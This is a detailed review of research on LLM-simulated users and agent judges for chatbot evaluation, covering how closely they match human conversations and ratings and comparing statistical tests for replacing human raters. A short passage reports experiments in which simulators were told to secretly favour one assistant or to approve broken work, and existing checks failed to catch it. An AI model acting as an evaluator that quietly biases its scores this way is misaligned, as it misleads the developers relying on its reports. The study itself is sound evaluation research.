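Training improved the simulator a lot, largely because the untrained version made too few human mistakes. Before training, the simulator predicted human results less well than testing the model with no user, and for Llama the trained version was only slightly better than no user. Noise in the human results explains much less of the mismatch here than in Jung and Na's study. Chang and colleagues estimate that if people using a model were exactly as accurate on each question as the model alone, the two sets of results would still correlate at 0.88 to 0.94. The trained simulator's correlation with human results is well below that range.

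### People and agents who rank the same models

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether agent judges rank systems as people do. In the study, 530 people each talked to four models on several subjects, without knowing which model was which, and ranked them for each subject. GPT-4o then took each person's place, using a profile of their background and values, and held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

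The simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as people did, and their estimates of how strongly each model was preferred correlated at 0.98 with people's estimates, although both results rest on only four models. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. The average tau between a person's ranking and the matching simulated ranking was 0.11, compared with 0.57 between a person's ranking and the ranking implied by the same person's scores. The simulated user chose the person's favourite 32.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

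That standard of self-consistency is demanding, because two different people would also disagree. Kirk and colleagues report each model's odds of being ranked first, which imply that the four models were favourites in about 33%, 31%, 20% and 16% of cases. Two people chosen at random would then share a favourite about

0.33² + 0.31² + 0.20² + 0.16² ≈ 27%

of the time (this calculation is not in the paper). On this estimate, a simulated user predicts a person's favourite slightly better than another participant would. That may be good enough for a developer who wants the most popular model, but not for one who wants to know which model suits a particular customer.

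The simulated users also strongly favoured whichever model came first in their prompt. They ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time, while people chose each position close to 25% of the time. Because Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models, the bias largely cancelled out of the overall ranking. With a fixed order, the bias could easily have decided the winner. Agents that rate one system at a time, like Jung and Na's, avoid this problem.

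A bias towards particular models does not cancel out in the same way. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle a user's emotions, used two LLMs as simulated users, and each gave its own model a higher score. With those models removed, the simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking. The simulators apparently share some preferences that people don't have. Two models in the middle of both simulated rankings came first and second when people judged. Annotators seemed to like phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which the simulators may have undervalued.

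Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether existing checks would detect a simulated user that favours one assistant. They told the simulator to excuse a chosen assistant's errors and praise its work. This changed the assistants' scores and ranks, but four earlier sets of checks, including those from *SimulatorArena*, did not detect the favouritism. Comparing the simulator's ranking directly with a reference ranking did detect it. The reference ranking came from real users' reactions, but the same LLM classified both the real and the simulated reactions, so any bias in that LLM could make the two rankings look more alike than they are.

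Agreement also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. *AutoSim* (2026) had simulated users rank 12 conversational search systems and compared the result with an official ranking by the US standards agency NIST. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.90. Among the six systems closest in quality, it was 0.33 on one year's data and 0.87 on another's. Successive versions of a chatbot are usually close in quality too, so a high correlation across a wide range of systems is only limited evidence that simulated users would rank two such versions as people do.

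The developer also has to use the same agents for both releases it compares. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) changed only the model that played the user, and the assistant's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 as the user. If the developer upgrades its agents between two releases, it needs to retest the old release with the new agents before it can tell which release is better.

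## Whether agents talk to the system as people do

An agent judge scores a conversation it has helped to create, so its scores could match people's even if it uses the chatbot quite differently. Jung and Na found that their agents wrote messages more than twice as long as people's, yet gave similar scores. They treat this as a good sign, describing it as "different conversation paths leading to comparable evaluative conclusions". A less reassuring explanation is that the agents both converse and score unrealistically, and the two errors may offset each other.

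### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a shop's chatbot helps customers whose parcels have not arrived. Customers often leave out the order number, and the chatbot performs poorly without it, so a neutral reader would rate their conversations 0.65 on average. The customers rate by the same standard and also give 0.65. An agent judge supplies the order number, date and address in its first message, so its conversation goes better and the neutral reader would rate it 0.80. But the agent rates 0.15 lower than the neutral reader would, so it also gives 0.65.

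The table adds two changes. First, the company releases a version of the chatbot that asks for missing details. Then customers and agents ask about opening hours, which doesn't require an order number.

| | Quality of people's conversations | People's scores | Quality of agents' conversations | Agents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parcel, old version | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Missing parcel, new version | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
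| Opening hours | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Customers rate the new version 0.13 higher. The agents' ratings don't improve, because the agents never left anything out, and a developer who had validated them on the old version would conclude that the update was worthless. The agents also underrate the chatbot on opening hours, because an easy conversation no longer offsets their strictness. An agent that conversed and rated as customers do would have matched them in all three rows.

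Something similar seems to have happened in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 146 people held 2,124 conversations with AI assistants about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study, and simulated users held 1,856. Both rated the variety of the assistant's suggestions from 0 to 2. For meals, their averages were close, at 1.59 for simulated users and 1.69 for people. But outside annotators who read the simulated users' meal conversations rated the variety at only 0.65 on average, and judged that 52% of the conversations offered a single option. The simulated users had apparently received little variety but rated it highly. The annotators did not score people's conversations, so stricter marking may also explain some of the gap.

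### How the conversations differ

In the most detailed comparison, by Zhou and colleagues, 451 people played the customer in τ-bench, which tests customer-service assistants for an airline and a shop. A program checks whether the assistant has changed the company's records correctly. The participants formed three groups, each covering all 165 tasks. The study also had 31 LLMs play the same customers, and both the people and the LLMs talked to the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

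The User-Sim Index (USI) summarizes how closely each LLM resembled people, from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, the way users give information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each averages several features, and the similarity on a feature is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the two, times 100. For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives

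2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100 ≈ 48

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged across groups of tasks of different difficulty. Eval is 100 minus the average gap between an LLM's ratings and people's, where the gap is a percentage of the rating scale.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The table's last column, which is not in the paper, gives each component's share of that difference.

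| Component | Between groups of people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42% |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11% |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 14% |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 6% |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 4% |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23% |

Style contributes most and success rates least, so a simulator can have a low index and still accurately estimate how often the assistant succeeds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, but its success-rate component was 91.9, the same as people's. Zhou and colleagues call the index a summary and recommend reporting its parts separately.

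In the transcripts, people wrote more tersely than GPT-4o. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only those, while GPT-4o gave them in a full sentence and added a second saying it didn't remember the order number. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the assistant opened the wrong booking, one person twice replied "Wrong reservation". People sometimes blamed the assistant outright, whereas GPT-4o tended to change its request. It did so in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% of people's. These last two percentages cover all messages, not just those that followed a mistake by the assistant.

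In Wang and colleagues' planning conversations, simulated users wrote 178 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, and people wrote 37. GPT-4o classed 99.8% of the simulated users as polite, compared with 4.7% of people. Simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice in 96% of conversations, and people did so in 14%. The two groups are not fully comparable, because people talked to assistants from several companies and simulated users talked only to GPT models.

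In *Lost in Simulation*, which also used τ-bench, simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per message, within the range of the human groups, but used polite expressions about twice as often. In *AutoSim*, simulated searchers averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and their queries almost never retrieved the same passages as a real user's. The difference in retrieval matters more than the difference in politeness because it means the system under test was working with different passages.

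### Success with simulated and real users

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose LLMs than with people, probably because these simulators gave complete information early and cooperated when it made mistakes. Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complex instructions, so a simulator that makes the assistant fail more often is not necessarily more realistic.

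An accurate overall success rate can also hide large errors. *Lost in Simulation* recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by the number of successes in five simulated runs, from zero to five. The simulated success rate therefore averages 50%, only 4.8 points above the 45.2% for American participants. The gap at each difficulty level averaged 15.1 points, but errors in opposite directions largely cancelled in the overall rate. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and only 39.0% of the time where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded.

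Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be luck. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks would probably have gone better in a rerun with the same simulator. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, because repeat runs would tend to move towards the 50% average, not past it.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. White speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, with a calibration error of 11.7 points. Black speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time, with an error of 20.3 points. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, although the second had only 22 people. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from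 each other or from those of Americans of the same age, but the simulation fitted young Indian participants as poorly as young speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not learn that its assistant served some groups worse.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap when the user had to work out which information mattered. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what kind of care they needed and which conditions might be relevant. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the same three chatbots.

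| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than the control group and no better at choosing care. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their answers. GPT-4o, playing the user, had instructions to behave as if it had no medical knowledge, but it may still have used that knowledge when deciding which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to accept.

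The simulated patients also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. For 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care. Regressing people's accuracy in choosing care on simulated accuracy gave slopes between 0.20 and 0.33, where 1 would mean that the two rose point for point. All-or-nothing results flatten the slope, so even a perfect ordering would give only 0.6 if simulated accuracy ran from 0% to 100% while people's ran from 20% to 80%. For naming conditions, however, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, so simulated accuracy had essentially no relationship with people's.

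### Ratings of the same conversation

An agent judge can score conversations differently from people even if it converses as they do. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the same survey that people had answered about the same conversations, so any difference came from the scoring. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task.

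If a simulated user rates leniently and also has an easy conversation, both errors raise its rating of the assistant. In Wang and colleagues' study, simulated users gave top marks for detail in 99.7% of their conversations. Outside annotators gave top marks to 88.9% of the same conversations, and people gave them to 68.3% of their own. The two errors appear to add up for detail, but they cancelled for the variety of meal suggestions, so a developer cannot assume that they will offset each other on other measures.

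### Prompts, personas and newer models

More detailed instructions may not make agents talk more like people overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a small initial experiment and say a better prompt might still work.

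Prompt changes had mixed results in *Lost in Simulation* too. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite improved its fit with Indian, Kenyan and African American participants but worsened it for White Americans. Adding an Indian name and home city reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the Kenyan equivalent increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyans. In *AutoSim*, no prompt made simulated searchers hard to detect. With every prompt, a classifier given one real and one simulated session would have identified which was which at least 85% of the time. Changing the model's weights closed much of the remaining gap.

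Simulated users do not always express their assigned personas in conversation either. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gave simulated users profiles with 11 features and used GPT-5.6 to check what the users wrote for those features. On average, the users clearly expressed only 15.4% of them. Of 329 contradictions of the profiles, 168 came from simulated experts who were supposed to want every detail but asked for a brief answer.

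More capable models are not reliably better at playing users. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. *MIMESIS* (2026) compares newer models with small ones trained to imitate users. One of its tests is MirrorBench, introduced in *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and designed to measure how human a user's messages seem, regardless of whether the task succeeds. On this test, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8, GPT-5.5 scored 51.7, and a trained model with about nine billion parameters scored 74.4. The gap was smaller on document-writing conversations from SimulatorArena, where the same small model scored 79.7 and Claude Opus 5 scored 78.1.

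Newer simulated users have other unusual habits. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) found that simulated users described their own next action in 23.8% of utterances, while people did so in 1.3%. The human figure is imprecise because it represents only two of 154 utterances.

The best counterexample is *SWE-Together* (2026), in which four annotators compared 156 pairs of real and simulated sessions with coding assistants and took the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). The annotators may have done slightly better than chance, but they clearly found the task hard. Yet *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) found that this simulator tended to reply passively throughout a session. Readers may not notice passivity in a transcript, but it changes how much the assistant has to work out for itself.

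### Why Jung and Na found a match

These results conflict with Jung and Na's less directly than they seem to. Jung and Na compared scores and found an average gap of 0.188 between a person and an agent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the gap between people's ratings and an LLM's ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 of the scale, depending on the model. The smallest of these gaps is not much larger than Jung and Na's. The human baselines differ much more, at 0.201 for Jung and Na and 0.026 for Zhou and colleagues.

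A gap of 0.026 is implausibly small for individual ratings. One step on a five-point scale is 0.25, so people would have to give identical answers about nine times out of ten. The figure may instead compare group averages, in which individual differences cancel out. If people's rating component were 80 instead of 97.4, their index would fall from 92.7 to 89.8, still far above the best simulator's. The evidence that simulated users converse differently therefore still holds, but the evidence that their ratings fall outside normal human disagreement is weaker than it appears.

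The tasks also differ. In τ-bench, a customer who leaves out one detail can cause the assistant to change the wrong order, which the program records as a failure. Jung and Na's raters asked for information, advice or help with a problem, then gave an overall score. A capable chatbot can give a reasonable answer to a vague or detailed question, so differences in wording may have had little effect. Their study also had far fewer human sessions, 86 compared with 495.

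Jung and Na's personas may have lowered an LLM's usually generous scores to roughly the human level, whether or not the agents' conversations resembled people's. Each agent tracks its trust, frustration, engagement, patience and fatigue, and updates them after every reply according to its personality. When GLM-5 scored the same conversations without personas, its averages were about 0.10 higher than the agents'. Testing this explanation would require GLM-5 to score the human transcripts as well. In a separate experiment, personas cut the standard deviation of agents' scores by 46%, and steadier scores reduce the human–agent difference even if the agents understand users no better.

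Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, also found similar scores but different behavior. They recorded 40 people using Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, then gave each person's profile to an agent that repeated the tasks and completed the same survey. Most ratings did not differ significantly, and the average number of turns was similar (1.9 for people, 2.1 for agents). But the sequences of actions had a similarity of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and agents clicked on more recommended products. The agent chose the same product as the person in 1.3% of cases.

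Part of that difference is ordinary variation between shoppers, since only 23% of people's choices duplicated another person's. Sun and colleagues do not report how similar two people's sequences of actions were, so there is no human baseline for the 0.11. The non-significant differences, in a sample of 40 people, also do not establish that the ratings were equivalent. The agents were significantly less satisfied with the products they chose, averaging 3.97 out of 5 against people's 4.5, which is another sign that LLMs do not always rate more leniently than people.

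### When an agent should probe harder than a customer

There is a good argument that agents need not resemble users. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault is real whether a customer or an agent triggered it, and an engineer can confirm it from the transcript. Jung and Na describe their expert agents as adversarial probes. These agents found 1.9 times as many categories of issue as less expert agents did. Many participants also said the agents' diaries contained issues that they themselves had missed.

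*Lost in Simulation* supports this use with an analysis of 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The assistant alone caused 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, because people more often misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. An engineer looking for the assistant's mistakes would find more of them per failed conversation with simulated customers.

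But longer and more precise messages are not always a harder test for the system. Wang and colleagues found more false statements in conversations with people than in those with simulated users, apparently because people asked for specific things such as weather forecasts and web links. An agent that always supplies the necessary details also cannot reveal that a chatbot fails to ask for them, which was one of the main problems in the medical study. A team looking for faults therefore needs vague and forgetful agents as well as expert ones.

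An agent that scores high on human-likeness may still be poor at finding faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built ten faults into simulated users, including a tendency to approve broken work, and checks adapted from the τ-bench study detected none of them. In their comparison of six simulators, the one that ranked assistants most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also concludes that strong resemblance to users does not guarantee a useful benchmark. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) measures separately whether simulated callers seem real and whether they expose a customer-service system's weaknesses.

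The argument fails when the developer wants to know what customers will think. Suppose a fault lowers a session's score by 0.50. If agents trigger it in 30 of 100 sessions and customers in 1, it lowers the agents' average by 0.15 and the customers' by 0.005. The agents have found a real fault, but their average overstates its effect on customers by a factor of 30.

Jung and Na claim that their agents probe harder than people but give similar scores. Both can be true if the agents mark more generously than people, or if harder questions barely affect the score. Their data offer some support for the second explanation, since experts' scores were only 0.03 lower than novices'. With a weaker chatbot, harder questions could cause many more failures, and the agents' scores could then fall well below customers'. The faults the agents find would still be useful, but a developer who also relies on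 their scores should check them against customers' again after a major change to the chatbot or its tasks.

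## Tests for replacing a human rater, and a design for raters who converse

A developer who wants to replace human raters with an LLM needs a rule for deciding when that is acceptable. Researchers proposed three such rules in 2025 and 2026 for LLMs that label finished material. None applies directly to an agent judge, which converses with the chatbot it rates, but a different study design can use them.

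### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the LLM with one person at a time. The test needs at least three people who have labelled many of the same items, and works like this:

1. Leave one person out, say Anna.
2. For each item, measure how well Anna's label agrees with the remaining people's labels, and how well the LLM's label does. For categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from the others' scores.
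3. Find the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as Anna (ρ_LLM) and the share on which Anna does at least as well as the LLM (ρ_Anna). Ties count towards both.
4. Test the null hypothesis that ρ_LLM ≤ ρ_Anna − ε. If the data reject it, the LLM beats Anna.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. The winning rate is the share of people the LLM beats, and the LLM passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

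Because the LLM is cheaper, the margin ε allows it to do somewhat worse than a person and still pass, which makes this a non-inferiority test. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.

They tried six LLMs on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the popular claim that LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other. On average, GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out expert on 77% of the MT-Bench comparisons, yet it beat none of the three experts. Ties count towards the expert's share as well as the LLM's, and each expert had labelled only about 82 items. Results also varied within the skin-lesion dataset, where all the LLMs that could read images passed when judging colour but struggled with shape.

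Calderon and colleagues prove that the best judge under their test always gives the majority label, or the mean score if the ratings are numerical. No individual rates like that, so the test is better suited to developers who want good ratings than to those who want to imitate a human rater.

Researchers can abuse the test by comparing the LLM with careless human raters. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the human raters agreed and, if agreement was low, to use a margin below 0.1 and more items.

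### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, ask whether a group of raters changes when an LLM takes someone's place. They measure the group's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement between raters of the same item and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The steps are:

1. Calculate α for a group of people.
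2. Replace one person's labels with the LLM's and calculate α again. Do this for each person in turn and average the results.
3. Repeat both calculations on many random resamples of the items.
4. Run an equivalence test (TOST) on the two sets of values. The null hypothesis is that they differ by more than a margin.

The margin is a fraction, such as 0.5, of the difference between the first human group's α and that of a second group of people who labelled the same items.

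He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings from MovieLens, with 19 people per group, and on the truthfulness of political statements about COVID-19 from PolitiFact, with 43 people per group. Each test used 100 items. As a control, they replaced people's labels with random ones. For each equivalence test, the table gives the larger of the two p-values.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
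| α, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| α with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| α with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p for GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p for random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

He and colleagues conclude that the LLM could pass for a human rater of films but not of political statements. The PolitiFact result can't support the conclusion about political statements. GPT-4o mini changed α by only 0.002, far less than the margin, and the random labels came closer to passing than it did. One reason is that the margin was unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten runs, so in some runs it was probably near zero, where no LLM could pass. The group was also too large for the test to be sensitive. He and colleagues derive that the effect of one replacement is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so one bad rater among 43 has little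 effect. Better evidence of a difference is that GPT-4o mini avoided the labels "true" and "false" and stayed near the middle of the scale.

Another problem with the MovieLens p-value of 0.004 is that the equivalence test treats the resamples as independent observations. Going from 50 resamples to 500 reduces the standard error by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2 without adding any ratings. The MovieLens p-values did tend to fall as the number of resamples rose. He and colleagues read this as increasing stability, but a researcher can get a smaller p-value just by drawing more resamples.

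### AltRA-Test

Both tests need to know who gave each label, and both need the same people to label many items. Crowdworkers often label a few items and leave. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet the requirements of the older tests. Their own test needs only three or more human labels per item, from anyone:

1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, as large as the original set.
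2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random. Calculate α over all the items and call it R_h.
3. In each set of three, replace one label at random with the LLM's. Calculate α again and call it R_m.
4. Calculate (R_m − R_h) + 0.1 × (1 − R_h).
5. Repeat many times (Omar and colleagues used 300 rounds on real data). The LLM passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

The null hypothesis is that the LLM lowers agreement by more than the margin, 0.1 × (1 − R_h). 1 − R_h measures human disagreement, so the margin allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. With more than three labels per set, the margin shrinks in the same proportion as the effect of one replacement. A percentile also avoids the fault in the Statistical Turing Test, because extra rounds only make the percentile more precise.

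Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed on 71 of 201 pairs of LLM and dataset (35%). With each LLM's best prompt they passed on 95 (47%), but choosing the best of up to five prompts gives an LLM several chances to pass. Passing depended most on the task. With the default prompt, every LLM passed at inferring the star rating from a restaurant review, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the LLM than without it.

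One set of images came with correct labels, which allowed a direct check of the test. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### The three tests on six conversations

In this invented example, three people and an LLM read six conversations with a chatbot and decide whether it solved the user's problem.

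| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Carla | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| LLM | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Each person disagrees with the other two once, and the LLM always sides with the majority.

The Alternative Annotator Test leaves out one person at a time, here starting with Anna. On conversation 3, the LLM agrees with both Ben and Carla, while Anna agrees with neither. The other five conversations are ties, so ρ_LLM = 6/6 = 1 and ρ_Anna = 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Leaving out Ben or Carla gives the same figures. Six conversations are too few for a significant result, but 30 in the same proportions would give t = −3.85 against each person at a margin of 0.1. The LLM would then beat all three and pass with a winning rate of 1.

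The other two tests need α. On three of the six conversations, two of the three pairs of people disagree, so D_o = (3 × 2/3) / 6 ≈ 0.333. The 18 human labels include 10 yeses and 8 noes, so

D_e = 2 × 10 × 8 / (18 × 17) ≈ 0.523

α = 1 − 0.333 / 0.523 ≈ 0.36

Replacing any one person with the LLM removes one of the three splits and raises α from 0.36 to 0.57 on average. The LLM therefore fails the Statistical Turing Test unless the margin is larger than this increase of 0.21. AltRA-Test replaces labels at random instead of whole people, but the average α is again about 0.57. The AltRA-Test result is 0.21 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.27, and the LLM would pass easily with enough conversations.

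The LLM fails only the test that requires it to be as inconsistent as a person. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version of AltRA-Test for researchers who want that requirement, but this version needs many more items. In simulations with 300 items, it accepted only 52% of LLMs that were exactly as accurate as people.

### Choosing between the tests

To compare the tests, Omar and colleagues simulated items with known correct labels, and people and LLMs that mislabel them at chosen rates. A good test should pass LLMs that are more accurate than people and fail those that are less accurate. With 200 items, AltRA-Test passed 98% of the more accurate LLMs and about 1% of the less accurate ones. At any false-pass rate below 5%, it passed a larger share of the more accurate LLMs than the other tests did.

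The next table covers a harder case, in which people tend to make the same mistake on an item and the LLM either shares this tendency or doesn't. Omar and colleagues used a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test here, because LLMs that improve agreement fail the original version.

| Share of LLMs that pass | AltRA-Test | Alternative Annotator Test | Statistical Turing Test, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
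| Shared mistakes, less accurate LLM | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Shared mistakes, more accurate LLM | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Only people's mistakes, less accurate LLM | 2% | 18% | 9% |
| Only people's mistakes, more accurate LLM | 91% | 90% | 91% |

On real data, AltRA-Test and the Alternative Annotator Test agreed in 68 of 94 cases and passed similar numbers of LLMs, 44 and 42 respectively, but they differed sharply on some datasets. On irony detection, AltRA-Test passed nine of 11 LLMs and the Alternative Annotator Test passed none. On the safety of chatbot conversations, AltRA-Test passed four and the Alternative Annotator Test passed nine. The Statistical Turing Test could run only on the safety data, where it passed two. Most of these datasets have no correct labels, so we can't tell which test was right when they disagreed.

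This is good evidence for AltRA-Test on tasks with a correct answer, but weaker evidence for using it on chatbot ratings, where two people can reasonably give different scores. The people who designed AltRA-Test also ran the comparison, although they include all three designers of the Alternative Annotator Test, which performed worse.

Omar and colleagues advise against using AltRA-Test when human agreement is below 0.2. The margin grows as people disagree more, so a useless judge can pass. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the danger begins. If the judge labels at random but uses each label as often as people do, only one of the three pairs in each set still consists of two people. Agreement falls by two-thirds, and this loss is within the margin when

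(2/3) × R_h < 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

which is true for any R_h below about 0.13. Sampling error makes passing somewhat harder in practice. In the simulations, a random judge never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, passed 6% to 12% of the time between 0.05 and 0.1, and passed 62% to 92% of the time below 0.05. Human agreement in both of He and colleagues' datasets was under 0.2.

### Why the tests do not fit agent judges

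All three tests compare ratings of the same item, but each of Jung and Na's 86 human conversations has only one human score, so agreement cannot be calculated.

A researcher could try to get around this by treating the task as the item. AltRA-Test doesn't need to know who gave each score, and every one of Jung and Na's 15 tasks has at least three human scores. But 15 items are far fewer than the 100 or so that Omar and colleagues recommend, and human agreement would be much too low. For numerical scores, α is roughly the share of the variance that lies between items. The earlier estimates put the variance of people's true task averages at 0.0008 and the variance of their scores within a task at 0.178² ≈ 0.0317, so

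α ≈ 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0317) ≈ 0.02

With enough tasks, a judge that scored at random would pass. Even if people's true averages varied as much as the agents' did, α would only be about 0.21.

A pass would also be hard to interpret, because an agent would look like a good replacement if its easy conversations offset its strict marking.

### Crossing who converses with who scores

The solution is to have people and agents score each other's conversations as well as their own:

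1. People and agents hold conversations with the same systems on the same tasks, and each gives a live score in the usual way.
2. The researcher removes names, scores and diaries from the transcripts and puts them all in one format.
3. People and agents who did not take part in a conversation score its transcript without knowing who wrote the user's messages.

At least three people should score each transcript so that the researcher has several human scores of the same item and can run AltRA-Test on the transcript scores. A pass would show only that agents can replace people as readers, not that they can replace them as users, so the design also compares the conversations.

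Earlier studies contain parts of this design. Zhou and colleagues rescored only transcripts of people's conversations. Wang, Geng and colleagues rescored only transcripts of conversations held by LLMs, as did Jung and Na. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 people read customer-service transcripts in which the same assistant talked to a real person or to one of two simulators. The readers judged whether the user was human but did not score the assistant.

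That study suggests that scorers can be blind to the source if the simulator is good enough. Readers took the better simulator for a human 80.4% of the time and real people 80.0%, but they took the ordinary simulator for a human only 46.5% of the time. With agents like Jung and Na's, whose messages are more than twice as long as people's, many scorers would probably guess the source. The researcher should ask scorers to guess the source after they have scored, and check whether those who guessed correctly scored differently.

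Agents should keep their personas when they score transcripts. Without personas, they might score differently, and the results would no longer describe the agents the developer plans to use. All scorers should also see the same description of what the user wanted.

### A model of the score

The score of one transcript by one scorer is a sum:

score = baseline + system + task + who conversed + who scored + (who conversed × who scored) + noise

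The system term is how much better or worse than average a chatbot is, and the task term is how easy the task is. The next two terms are the average effects of having an agent instead of a person hold the conversation and score it, respectively. The interaction is how much agents' scores for agents' conversations differ from what those two effects predict. If agents prefer the way other agents write, for example, that preference will appear in the interaction.

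*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for assessing automated graders, uses models of this kind. Its models include terms for the grader, the system that produced the answer, the item, and interactions between them. They have no term for who held the conversation, because the graders all read answers to fixed questions, but a researcher can add one.

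The framework treats individual people and LLMs as members of two groups and estimates each grader's strictness and each group's average. This keeps the researcher from mistaking one very harsh person's scores for a difference between people and LLMs. The researcher should also give each transcript its own term in the model, because scores of the same transcript are not independent.

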